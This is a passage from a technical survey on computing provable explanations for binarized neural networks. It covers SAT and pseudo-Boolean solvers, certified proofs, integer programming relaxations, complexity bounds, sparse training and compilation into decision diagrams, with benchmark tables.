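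For a single neuron, the auxiliary variables of the two-way sequential counter let a clause-based solver infer everything a native solver can, so the native solver's advantage is speed. When one pixel changes, the native solver updates a count, while a clause-based solver may have to set hundreds of auxiliary variables. However, those variables allow a learned clause to include a partial count, such as "at least 30 of the first 60 literals", which a native solver cannot express with a single literal.

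### MiniSatCS

In 2020 Jia and Rinard built MiniSatCS by adding reified cardinality constraints to MiniSat, a small, highly optimized SAT solver. The usual procedure of guessing values and learning from conflicts also works with constraints that are not clauses, if the solver can identify which values they force and which earlier values were responsible. MiniSatCS counts each neuron's true and false literals and updates the counts when a literal changes, so it doesn't have to rescan them all.

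They compared it with three other solvers on robustness queries. For MiniSat, they encoded the constraints as sequential counters. Z3, a general SMT solver, translated the constraints into sorting circuits, and RoundingSat worked directly on the pseudo-Boolean inequalities. The table gives mean times in seconds for 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat |
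|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven layers | 0.664 | 33.9 | 146.6 | 225.9 |
| MNIST, seven layers, trained to resist attacks | 0.034 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 173.9 |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 0.267 | 0.361 | 411.6 | 327.3 |

Across all the reported comparisons, MiniSatCS was between 1.35 and 5,105 times faster than the alternatives, and 40 times faster on average. The second-fastest solver varied between comparisons.

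Cardinality networks made less difference than their growth rate suggests. They reduced MiniSat's mean time from 0.060 to 0.034 seconds on one small MNIST network but raised it from 0.242 to 0.388 seconds on a larger one. Training had reduced the average threshold in the larger network to below 3, and even the sequential counter is compact at thresholds that small. Cardinality networks should help more when a neuron's threshold is about half its number of inputs, but this experiment doesn't test that.

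A serious drawback of MiniSatCS for explanations is that nobody could independently check its "unsatisfiable" answers, because the standard proof format for SAT solvers has no step for reified cardinality constraints.

### Certified answers

Yang, Tan and colleagues removed this drawback in 2025 with CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which applies the same four rules as MiniSatCS but gives shorter reasons for its conclusions. Suppose all four literals of h1 are true and the solver has assumed that h1 is silent. Any three of the literals are enough for a contradiction, but MiniSatCS puts all four in the conflict clause, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes exactly three. A shorter clause rules out more combinations and should also help keep unnecessary pixels out of a core.

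Each neuron takes one line in the input file. If the numbers 1 to 4 stand for the pixels and 5 for h1, the line is

b 1 2 -3 -4 0 3 5 0

The line lists the four literals, with minus signs for negations, and then gives the threshold 3 and the output 5. The zeros mark where the list and the line end.

When a neuron's constraint forces a value that contributes to a conflict, the solver writes the corresponding clause into the proof. For h1 this might be ¬h1 ∨ x1 ∨ ¬x3. The checker tests the clause by assuming that h1 fires, x1 is white and x3 is black. Two of the four literals in h1's constraint are then false, so at most two can be true. That is too few for h1 to fire, which contradicts the assumption and confirms the clause.

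Listing the cases would give these same clauses, but the solver writes down only the ones it uses. The proof above for {x1, x4} needs eight of the 36 clauses in the listed version of the four-pixel network. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the solver writes a tiny fraction of the 10^234 possible clauses. The checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, is a separate program that has been formally proved correct down to the machine code.

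Yang and colleagues tested this combination on 960 robustness queries from the benchmark of *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*. Each query asks whether flipping a limited number of input bits can change the label. The correct answer was no for 125 of the queries, and establishing this requires a proof. Each tool had 500 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Solver | Form of the neurons | Solved | Solved, with a checked proof |
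|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | pseudo-Boolean | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | native | 125 | 124 |

The native approach certified 99% of these answers, compared with 62% for the best alternative. RoundingSat solved nearly every case, but its checker, VeriPB, confirmed only about half of the proofs in time. On the cases both could certify, the native approach was nine times faster than CaDiCaL and 18 times faster than RoundingSat, counting both solving and checking. Without proofs, it was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. Both solved all 960 queries; CryptoMiniSat-BNN took at most 75 seconds per query and MiniSatCS at most 309.

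These percentages may not carry over to explanations, because a robustness query allows a few flips anywhere in the image, while a sufficiency query lets particular pixels, often hundreds of them, take any value.

### Certified counts

The same researchers also certified counting queries, which ask how many of the allowed changes alter the label. Their program adds random constraints, each requiring an odd number of true values in a randomly chosen set of variables. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. When few enough remain, the program lists them and doubles their number once for each added constraint. For example, if 50 solutions remain after 60 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2^60, or about 6 × 10^19. With the settings used in the tests, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

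The certificate contains the listed solutions and a proof that there are no others. It shows that the program carried out the procedure correctly, but even a correct run has a 20% chance of giving a poor estimate. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, the native version certified 827 of the 960 counts, or 86%. The clause-based version certified only 41, or 4%, although it finished counting in 663 cases. Its certificates recorded the value of every auxiliary variable in every listed solution, which made them too large to check in time.

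### Why an explanation needs a checkable proof

Certification exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron was silent, the solver negated the neuron's literals to keep using the "at least" form but didn't update its record of which values to watch for, so it miscounted and drew false conclusions. Yang and colleagues write that conventional testing would have had trouble finding the error.

An error like this could make a solver return "unsatisfiable" for a set of pixels that does not determine the label. The deletion algorithm would then drop a pixel that the explanation needs, and the result would look like any other explanation. A user testing random images would be unlikely to find one that matches the explanation but gets a different label. Someone who buys software that promises proven explanations would therefore have to trust the seller's solver, unless the software also supplies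 a certificate that the buyer can verify with the checker.

A complete certificate for a sufficient reason can be quite small. It needs one proof, for the final set of pixels. To show that every pixel in the set is necessary, it also needs one image per pixel, which matches the original on all the other pixels in the set but gets a different label. The deletion algorithm has already found these images, and anyone can check them by running the network. The earlier "unsatisfiable" answers need no proofs of their own, because the final proof covers everything the algorithm removed.

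One altered image and one proof are enough to verify a minimal change set. The image shows that flipping every pixel in the set changes the label, and the proof establishes that the label cannot change if every pixel outside the set and at least one pixel inside it keep their colours.

The checker takes the input file as given, so a certificate does not rule out errors in translating the trained weights into constraints. The native format helps here too, because comparing one line per neuron with the weights is much easier than auditing millions of clauses.

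### The price of listing subsets

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) shows how much a poor encoding can hurt performance. It studies spiking networks, which are close relatives of BNNs. A spiking network receives an image as on-or-off signals over one or more time steps. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The total returns to zero after the neuron fires and otherwise carries over to the next step. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier trained networks with one hidden layer and weights of 0 and 1 to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 9. These networks were 92% to 95% accurate on test images.

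They used the deletion algorithm to compute sufficient reasons for the output at a single time step. They ran it in Z3 twice, once with a propositional formula and once with integer sums.

| Hidden neurons | Mean time, SAT version | Mean time, SMT version | Mean pixels in a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1 hours | 192 seconds | 98 |
| 16 | 5.8 hours | 483 seconds | 214 |
| 32 | 10.7 hours | 491 seconds | 164 |

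The SMT version was between 44 and 209 times faster than the SAT version, which encodes the condition for a neuron to fire by listing every set of inputs large enough to reach the threshold. A neuron with 40 connected inputs and a threshold of 20 has about 619 billion such sets. The paper doesn't explain how the program kept these lists manageable. A sequential counter would encode the same condition in a few thousand clauses, but Kar and colleagues did not test one. Their result therefore shows that listing subsets is slow, and is little evidence of how a SAT solver would perform with a better encoding.

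The number of solver calls grows only linearly with the number of pixels, and they also argue from this that the method scales well. But the time for a single call can grow much faster.

With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the networks could recognize all ten digits. When only the SMT version was used, the search took an average of an hour with 32 hidden neurons, 47 minutes with 64 and 16 minutes with 128. The reasons contained 280, 432 and 437 pixels respectively, so the larger networks had longer reasons but took less time to explain.

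Kar and colleagues compared these reasons with SHAP's scores. In their networks, some pixels have a weight of zero for every hidden neuron and cannot affect the output at all. A sufficient reason never includes such a pixel, because the rest of the set is still sufficient without it. SHAP often scored these pixels above the cutoff for relevance:

| Samples | Mean time in seconds | Share of "relevant" pixels with no connection |
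|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 | 37% |

These errors differ from the flaw in exact SHAP scores described at the start. Under the exact calculation, a pixel with no connection scores 0, because fixing it never changes the average output. The errors here come from sampling, which is consistent with their becoming less frequent as the sample grows. They also depend on the cutoff, which the paper does not give. A stricter cutoff would presumably remove some of them.

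### Integer programming and its fractions

Integer programming suits the search for smallest change sets because it is designed to find optima. It can also limit changes in several ways, such as by their sum or by the largest change in any pixel. It is weak on BNNs because the solver starts by letting every variable take fractional values.

The relaxation alone can't prove that the set {x1, x4}, with x1 black and x4 white, guarantees output 1. Suppose x2 and x3 are both white. In the real network, h1 and h2 fire and the output is 1. But with s = 3, the inequality s ≤ 2 + 2·h1 only requires h1 to be at least 0.5, and the same goes for h2. The relaxed problem therefore allows both to be 0.5 and h3 to be 0, which gives a total of 1, low enough for output 0. To rule this out, the solver has to split the problem into cases, such as h1 = 0 and h1 = 1. The total is at least 4/3 in both cases, which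 completes the proof. A large network may require thousands of such splits.

Kim and Luedtke reduce the number of splits by working through the network one layer at a time before the main search begins. They look for neurons whose output is the same for every allowed input, and for pairs of neurons that can never have a certain combination of outputs. In the example, no two hidden neurons can be silent together, which gives three new constraints:

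h1 + h2 ≥ 1, h1 + h3 ≥ 1, h2 + h3 ≥ 1

Adding these constraints gives 2(h1 + h2 + h3) ≥ 3, so h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 1.5. Output 0 is now impossible even when the variables can take fractional values, so the solver doesn't need to branch on any of them.

On nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers, these constraints brought the relaxed optimum much closer to the true optimum. The average gap, measured as a percentage of the largest possible lead of a wrong label, fell from between 116% and 180%, depending on the network, to between 14% and 32%. Over 445 robustness queries with a one-hour limit, the number solved rose from 376 to 431, the average time fell from 212 to 25 seconds, and the average number of cases in the search fell from about 9,200 to 7. An earlier set of constraints, which describe each neuron separately, did not help and slightly slowed the search.

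These queries allowed only small total changes, which is the main caveat in applying the results to explanations. Kim and Luedtke did not look for pair constraints in the first hidden layer because such constraints are rare there when the changes are small and the network is dense. A sufficiency query with hundreds of free pixels would probably leave fewer neurons with a constant output, so the method might save less time.

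### Verifiers that can answer "don't know"

We can also keep the relaxation and skip the case splits. This gives a sound but incomplete verifier, which proves only true statements but cannot prove all of them. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explanations for conventional networks, describes such a verifier's third possible answer as "don't know".

*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović et al., 2024) develops a relaxation of this kind for BNNs. If a neuron computes the sum b and outputs a, which is −1 or +1, then a² = 1 and a × b ≥ 0. The task is to find the smallest possible lead of the current label over a rival label under these conditions. Products of variables make this hard, so the method replaces each product with a new variable. It then requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every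 matrix of real products satisfies. The new problem is much easier to solve, and its optimum is never above the true minimum, so the rival label cannot win if that optimum is positive.

Adding constraints that are redundant in the original problem but not in the relaxed one makes the relaxation more accurate. The resulting bounds were up to 55% more accurate than those from linear relaxations. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues report average speed-ups of 4.5 times when the limit applies to each pixel separately and 11.4 times when it applies to the overall distance from the original image. The method also accepts grey-scale images without converting them to black and white.

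*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) gets a similar guarantee by shrinking the network. It merges neurons that behave alike and computes a range of outputs that always contains the original network's output. If a set of pixels guarantees the label for the whole range, it also guarantees the label in the original network.

An incomplete verifier can therefore prove that a set of pixels is sufficient, and this proof is as good as one from an exact solver. It cannot prove that the set is minimal, because an inconclusive result may mean either that a smaller set is not sufficient or that the bounds were too loose. If we run the deletion algorithm on 1100 with only the fractional relaxation, without pair constraints, it can remove x3, because with x1, x2 and x4 fixed, the total of the hidden neurons is at least 4/3 and output 0 is impossible. The relaxation then fails to prove that {x1, x4} is sufficient,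 as we saw, so the algorithm keeps x2 although it is unnecessary.

Images can settle some of the open cases. The image 0100 has output 0 and agrees with the original on x2 and x4, which proves that x1 cannot be removed from {x1, x2, x4}. The image 1111 likewise proves that x4 cannot be removed. No such image exists for x2, so only this pixel requires a call to an exact solver, which would show that it can be removed.

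## Computational cost and networks trained to reduce it

Better encodings and solvers shorten each query, but unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, every solver will be too slow on some queries about BNNs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses a few complexity classes to describe how hard the main explanation tasks are for conventional networks with binary inputs. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly (in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size). For questions in coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. The complete problems of a class are its hardest ones.

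| Task | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a set of pixels is sufficient | coNP-complete | one image with another label proves a "no", but a "yes" covers every filling |
| Find a minimal sufficient reason | at most one such check per pixel | the deletion algorithm |
| Decide whether k pixels can be sufficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | even after a lucky guess of the set, the coNP check remains |
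| Decide whether k flips can change the label | NP-complete | the flipped image proves a "yes" |
| Count the fillings that get a given label | #P-complete | equivalent to counting a formula's solutions |
| List all sufficient reasons | exponential time in some cases | there can be exponentially many |

Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a SAT solver answered every call instantly, so finding the smallest reason would remain hard even with such a solver. #P is the counting counterpart of NP.

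The deletion algorithm makes only a linear number of solver calls, but the time for a single call can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Hard from the second layer on

Barceló and colleagues proved these results for networks with the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The proofs rely on the fact that such a network can imitate any Boolean formula. A BNN can do this even more directly, at least if some weights may be zero. Take the formula from the first section:

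(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c)

We give the network one hidden neuron per clause, with weight zero for the variable that the clause leaves out. Each hidden neuron fires when at least one of its two literals is true, and the output is 1 when all three fire. The network therefore outputs 1 exactly when its input satisfies the formula.

The all-white image makes a ∨ b false, so its output is 0. The empty set of pixels is sufficient for this 0 only if no image gets output 1, meaning that the formula has no solution. So a program that could always check sufficient sets quickly could also quickly decide whether any given formula is satisfiable. Networks limited to weights of −1 and +1 can also represent these formulas by using extra neurons, for example by giving two copies of a hidden neuron opposite weights so that they cancel out.

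Most of the tasks are easy for a single neuron. The greedy algorithm mentioned earlier finds a smallest sufficient reason, and Barceló and colleagues show that flipping the features with the largest contributions first gives a smallest change set without a search. The exception is listing all sufficient reasons, since even one neuron can have more than 10^102 of them.

Finding only a few flips may be harder in networks with more layers. Barceló and colleagues compare networks of different depths using a hierarchy of complexity classes built from majority gates, which are essentially BNN neurons that fire when more than half of their inputs are 1. If the classes in this hierarchy are all different, which nobody has proved, the search for a few flips is harder in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6. That gap is too wide for us to draw conclusions about BNNs with two to five layers.

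### Approximate answers

Finding a reason close to the smallest is also hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for ReLU networks with n inputs, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee a reason within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the smallest, for any ε > 0. For an image of 784 pixels, the square root of n is 28, which gives an idea of how weak a guarantee is still hard to obtain in the worst case. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n, so it doesn't rule out a good method for 784 pixels in particular.

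Allowing a few exceptions makes even minimal reasons hard to find. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues explain that this happens because fixing one more pixel can lower the probability that the label stays the same. Suppose we want a set of pixels that preserves the output of 1 for the four-pixel image 1101 in at least 70% of all fillings. Starting from the whole image, removing x1, x2 or x3 lowers the share to 50%, so the deletion algorithm keeps all three. It then removes x4 and returns {x1, x2, x3}, even though x1 alone preserves the output in 75% of fillings. The tests of x1, x2 and x3 failed because x4, which is black and works against output 1, was still fixed.

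One pass of deletion is therefore no longer enough. Finding a minimal probabilistic sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, where a minimal non-probabilistic one is easy to find. Bassan and colleagues showed that the problem becomes easy if we look for one set of pixel positions to use for every image and average the probability over a fixed dataset. Fixing more pixels then never lowers the average, so we can find a minimal set in polynomial time, even for a neural network. However, this set describes the network's general behaviour and cannot explain why a particular image of a 3 got its label.

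### The refuted hypothesis

Many lower bounds in the literature on hard problems assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three literals. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is some constant above zero. As Lance Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs only

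2^O(n log log n / √log n)

apart from a polynomial factor, and it works for clauses of any fixed length. The exponent still grows almost as fast as n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Mazor and Pass have since found an elementary proof of 18 pages.

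Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, although they may still be true. The results in the table above never depended on it, because they place each task in a complexity class. A faster exponential algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't move any task to another class, nor does it settle P versus NP, which is still open.

The new algorithms have not made practical solvers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* from the algorithm's parameters that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat clause learning, the method practical solvers use.

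A further obstacle for BNNs is that the time bound depends on the number of variables in the formula, most of which are auxiliary. The 2018 formulas had 1.4 million variables on average for images of 784 pixels. Even if the new exponent were only a thousandth of the number of variables, it would be 1,400, so trying all 2^784 images would be faster. Fortnow says the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem for the same reason, since translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

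### What slows a solver down

Worst-case results don't establish whether trained networks produce hard formulas. Narodytska and colleagues (2020) examined BNN formulas from a solver developer's point of view and identified several features that make them hard to solve.

Dense weights are one reason the SAT encoding is large. A standard BNN has no zero weights, so every neuron in the first hidden layer counts over all 784 pixels and needs a large sequential counter.

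Another reason the formulas are hard to solve is that they encode each neuron as an equivalence, which limits what the solver can infer. Suppose the solver has set only x3 to black in the four-pixel network. If the formula required at least three of x1, x2, ¬x3 and ¬x4 to be true, the solver could immediately infer that x1 and x2 are black and x4 is white. But the formula says that h1 fires exactly when at least three of them are true. While the solver has not assigned a value to h1, it can't infer anything, so it has to guess more values before it reaches a conflict.

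Neurons in the same layer also share little that an encoder could reuse. The count-sharing method of Cheng and colleagues needs groups of pixels on which several neurons have identical weights. Two random rows of 784 weights match on about half of the pixels, but ten random rows all match on only about 784/2^9, or one or two pixels. Training doesn't produce random rows, but the standard procedure doesn't encourage repeated patterns, and Narodytska and colleagues describe the amount of sharing as rather small.

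The last problem is that the layers form a chain, in which neighbouring layers share only the variables for the neurons' outputs, a small fraction of the total. The clauses for the network alone never contradict each other, because every image has an output. Conflicts arise when a query fixes pixels at one end and a label at the other, and the solver has to follow the consequences through every layer in between. Narodytska and colleagues argue that a solver would find conflicts sooner if it worked steadily from one end to the other instead of jumping between layers. The attack method of Khalil and colleagues works this way, starting from the output, but in 2020 no SAT solver was designed to do so.

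### Training with zeros and fixed signs

Narodytska and colleagues then changed the training to reduce the first two problems. This requires access to the training process, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

The modified training makes the weights sparse by allowing zeros. It uses the sign of a weight's real-valued copy if the copy's absolute value is at least a threshold T, and zero otherwise. For MNIST, T was 0.04. With that threshold, a neuron whose real-valued weights are 0.31, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.27 gets the weights +1, 0, 0 and −1, and counts two literals instead of four. The rule applies throughout training, so the remaining weights can adjust to the missing ones. Some networks were also trained with L1 regularization, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes more of them to zero.

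To weaken the equivalences, they encouraged neurons to have a fixed sign. For each neuron, they calculated a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the normalized sum over a range of inputs. If both are positive, the neuron always fires in that range, and if both are negative, it never does. In either case the encoder can replace the whole constraint with a constant. Training adds the term

−tanh(1 + l × u)

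to the quantity it minimizes. With l = −3 and u = 5 the term is close to +1, and with l = 2 and u = 5 it is close to −1, so training favours bounds with the same sign. On average, this fixed about 40% of the signs.

The networks had hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. The table gives the results for MNIST, with formula sizes for queries that allow each pixel to change by up to 5 grey levels.

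| Training | Accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5% | 623,000 | – | – |
| Zeros allowed | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| Zeros, fixed signs | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 | 146,000 |
| Zeros, L1 | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Zeros, L1, fixed signs | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 |

The sparse networks kept between 20,000 and 41,000 weights across MNIST and two harder datasets, one of clothing and one of digits on photographic backgrounds. On the harder datasets they were more accurate than the standard networks, by up to 5.7 percentage points. Narodytska and colleagues say the formulas were about 50 times smaller than those of 2018, although the networks were much larger. Fixing the signs usually made the formulas smaller still, but made them larger for the MNIST networks with L1.

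The robustness tests used 100 images per dataset, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. None of the queries on the standard networks could be solved, mostly because the program that writes the clauses ran out of its 10 gigabytes of memory. For the sparse networks, the SAT solver answered at least 95% of the queries in all but one of the settings. Fixing the signs made it another three to six times faster. An integer programming solver also benefited but solved fewer queries. On two of the datasets, unlike the SAT solver, it was slowest when the allowed change was medium-sized.

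Counting queries also became easier. A counting program estimated the number of misleading changes within 10 minutes for about 80% of the images that had any. In the earlier benchmark study, many counts for a network with about 50,000 weights were unfinished after 24 hours.

The faster proofs came with lower robustness. With changes of up to 5 grey levels, the solver found successful attacks on 13 of the 100 MNIST images for the network with zeros and L1. Fixing the signs as well raised the number to 43. Among the vulnerable images, the average share of allowed changes that fooled the network was about the same in both cases, 7% and 5%. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, which would not have revealed the problem. Anyone who retrains a network to make it easier to explain should therefore test its robustness again.

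### From one query to hundreds

These were all robustness queries, and each needed one solver call per image. Finding a sufficient reason can take 784 calls. A single explanation would then take 13 minutes at one second per call, or almost 22 hours if every call took the full 100 seconds. Unsatisfiable cores can eliminate many of the calls, but the remaining calls may be harder than the queries in the test.

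Most pixels were constants in the robustness queries, but in a sufficiency query every pixel outside the set is free, which makes the formula larger. If the zeros in the sparse MNIST network with 32,000 weights are spread evenly, each first-layer neuron keeps about 40 of its 784 inputs. With a threshold of about 20, its sequential counter would need about 800 auxiliary variables, so the 500 neurons would need about 400,000, six times as many variables as the whole robustness formula. A standard network would need more than 150 million for the same layer, so sparse weights should help explanations at least as much as they help robustness proofs.

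Fixed signs should help less. For the image 1100, if only x3 can change, h1 always has three true literals and always fires, so we can replace it with a constant. If x2 can change as well, h1 may have only two true literals, so we must keep its constraint. As the deletion algorithm removes pixels, more of the image can change and fewer neurons remain constant. The gain of three to six times may therefore hold for the first few calls and disappear by the last ones. We can't tell from the robustness tests how quickly this happens.

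Training can also reduce the number of calls. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, the network has a second output that marks the pixels it proposes as a sufficient reason. During training, the program keeps those pixels, changes the others and runs the network again. The program penalizes the network if the label changes and for every pixel the network marks. In the strictest version, the program searches for the changes to the other pixels that are most likely to change the label.

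The marked set is not proven sufficient, since the search can miss a change to the other pixels that alters the prediction. For a BNN, one solver call could check the set. If it had 100 pixels and passed, the deletion algorithm would need at most 100 more calls to make it minimal, for a total of at most 101 instead of 784. The experiments used conventional networks, so it is unknown how often sets marked by a BNN would pass.

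### Networks made of logic gates

A more radical solution is to train a network that needs no counting. In a logic gate network, each neuron takes two inputs and applies a Boolean function chosen during training, such as "and", "or" or "differs from". *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes each gate directly in clauses and uses a SAT solver to check robustness and fairness over all inputs instead of around one image.

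The four-pixel network shows how much smaller such a formula can be. It computes x1 ∧ (¬x4 ∨ (x2 ≠ x3)), which takes three gates:

g1 ⇔ (x2 ≠ x3)

g2 ⇔ (¬x4 ∨ g1)

o ⇔ (x1 ∧ g2)

The first line takes four clauses and each of the others takes three. The total is 10 clauses and 7 variables, while the same function as a BNN takes 36 clauses and 8 variables. A gate with two inputs needs at most four clauses, so the formula grows in proportion to the number of gates. For a BNN with dense layers, a sequential counter grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs to each neuron.

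Gates also make the solver's inferences local and short, but checking a sufficient reason remains coNP-complete because any propositional formula is a network of gates. A network needs enough gates to reach a useful accuracy, and a long chain of small gates can still be difficult for a solver.

### Ordinary networks

Researchers have also extended provable explanations to conventional networks. Whether binarizing is still worthwhile depends on how much the pixels outside the explanation are allowed to vary. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, let these pixels take any value, as in the definition used here. They run the deletion algorithm on ReLU networks with an integer programming solver, and calculate a range of possible values for every neuron before each solver call.

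A neuron's sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is as large as possible and each input with a negative weight is as small as possible. The reverse gives the smallest sum. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the tested pixel is unnecessary and no solver call is needed. Otherwise, the ranges simplify the solver's problem. For example, a ReLU neuron whose sum is never positive becomes a constant zero.

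On an MNIST network with six layers of eight neurons, this reduced the average time per image from 459 to 126 seconds. On the smallest MNIST network, which has four layers of eight, it increased the time from 73 to 122 seconds. The solver took only 0.13 seconds in total for the 20 images in each test, so nearly all the time went into other steps, mainly computing the ranges. Faster code for those steps might therefore help more than a faster solver. But the networks are tiny, with 8 to 10 neurons per layer.

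Computing explanations is feasible for much larger networks if the free pixels may change only by a limited amount. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses this weaker definition, along with the merged networks described earlier. When a merged network fails to prove that a pixel is unnecessary, the program runs the original network on the image that caused the failure. If the label changes, the pixel stays in the explanation. Otherwise, merging caused the failure, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and retries. This restores the guarantee that the final set of pixels is minimal.

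The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for MNIST and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. Anchor took about a second or less per image, but even with the limited changes, its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The table compares these times with those for the binary spiking networks of Kar and colleagues, for which the reasons also hold whatever values the free pixels take.

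| Work | Network | Free pixels | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kar and colleagues | binary, one hidden layer of 128 neurons, MNIST | any value | 16 minutes |
| Gomes and colleagues | ReLU, 4 to 6 layers of 8 to 10 neurons, MNIST | any value | 2.0 to 2.4 minutes |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | conventional, MNIST | limited change | 2.0 minutes |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | conventional, CIFAR-10 | limited change | 20 minutes |
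| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | conventional, GTSRB | limited change | 2.8 hours |

The binary network is the largest one tested with unrestricted pixels, which suggests that binarizing helps. This evidence is weak, though, because the network has only one hidden layer and the experiments used different solvers and computers. The sparse BNNs of Narodytska and colleagues had 1,100 hidden neurons, but their tests allowed only limited changes to each image and needed only one query per image. A fair test would be to train a BNN and a ReLU network to the same accuracy and compute sufficient reasons for both with the free pixels unrestricted.

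## Compiling the network into a decision diagram

A SAT solver runs a new search for every question about a network, and finding one sufficient reason can take hundreds of searches. Knowledge compilation instead converts the network once into a decision diagram, after which many questions take only one pass each over the diagram. The conversion is the hard part, and it fails if the diagram outgrows the computer's memory.

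### A neuron as a diagram

Shi and colleagues use the example of a neuron with three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Trying all eight inputs shows that this is the same condition as A + B − C ≥ 1. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents it as a flow chart that tests one input at a time:

| Node | Tests | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
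| 1 | A | node 3 | node 2 |
| 2 | B | node 4 | output 1 |
| 3 | B | output 0 | node 4 |
| 4 | C | output 1 | output 0 |

"Ordered" means that every path tests the inputs in the same order. A tree that tested all three inputs on every path would have seven nodes. The diagram has four because some paths end early and two paths share node 4. They can share it because the output depends only on C when exactly one of A and B is 1.

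A sentential decision diagram (SDD) can test several inputs at once, as long as the cases at each node exclude one another and cover everything. For this neuron, the top node has three cases:

- A and B are both 1: output 1.
- Exactly one of them is 1: output 1 if C is 0.
- Both are 0: output 0.

Every OBDD is also an SDD, and for some functions the SDD can be exponentially smaller.

We can easily count the inputs that give output 1 on both kinds of diagram. The cases at a node never overlap, so we can add their counts. The two parts of a case share no variables, so we can multiply their counts. Here the three cases contribute 1 × 2, 2 × 1 and 1 × 0, so four of the eight inputs give output 1. We can't count this way from clauses because they share variables.

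### From one neuron to a whole network

Suppose the weights and the threshold are whole numbers. Once we have set the first few inputs, they affect the output only through how much of the threshold is left to reach. The compiler therefore needs at most one node for each combination of next input and remaining threshold. The size of the diagram and the time to build it grow at most in proportion to n × W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold.

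Weights of −1 and +1 keep W small. For a neuron that needs at least k of n literals to be true, the construction in *BDD4BNN* uses a grid of k × (n − k + 1) nodes. This gives the four nodes above when k = 2 and n = 3, and 153,846 nodes when k = 407 and n = 784. The sequential counter needs 1.3 million clauses for the larger neuron.

Real-valued weights are harder. We can multiply them by a power of ten and round to whole numbers, but each extra decimal place makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tested this with single neurons that took 256 pixels as input and distinguished zeros from ones. One digit of precision gave 97.8% accuracy and two digits gave 98.6%. With five digits, compilation ran out of memory for all ten neurons they tried.

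The compiler then joins the neurons' diagrams. Joining two SDDs of sizes s and t with "and" takes time proportional to s × t, but a long sequence of such steps can take exponential time. After half of the 784 pixels, a neuron's running count can have 393 values. A diagram for ten neurons that read the same pixels may need a separate node for each combination of their counts, or up to 10^26 nodes. This is an upper limit because many combinations never occur or lead to the same label. The actual size depends on the network.

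Unless P = NP, every compiler must take more than polynomial time on some networks. This is because a finished diagram immediately shows whether at least one image gets a given label, and answering that question for BNNs is NP-complete.

### Questions that become cheap

A pass over a diagram takes time roughly proportional to its size, whereas a solver call has no such limit.

| Question | With a diagram | With a SAT solver |
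|---|---|---|
| Is this set of pixels sufficient? | one pass | one call |
| How few flips change this image's label? | one pass | several calls |
| Does the network ever use this pixel? | one pass | one call on two copies of the network |
| How many images get this label? | one pass | a counting program |
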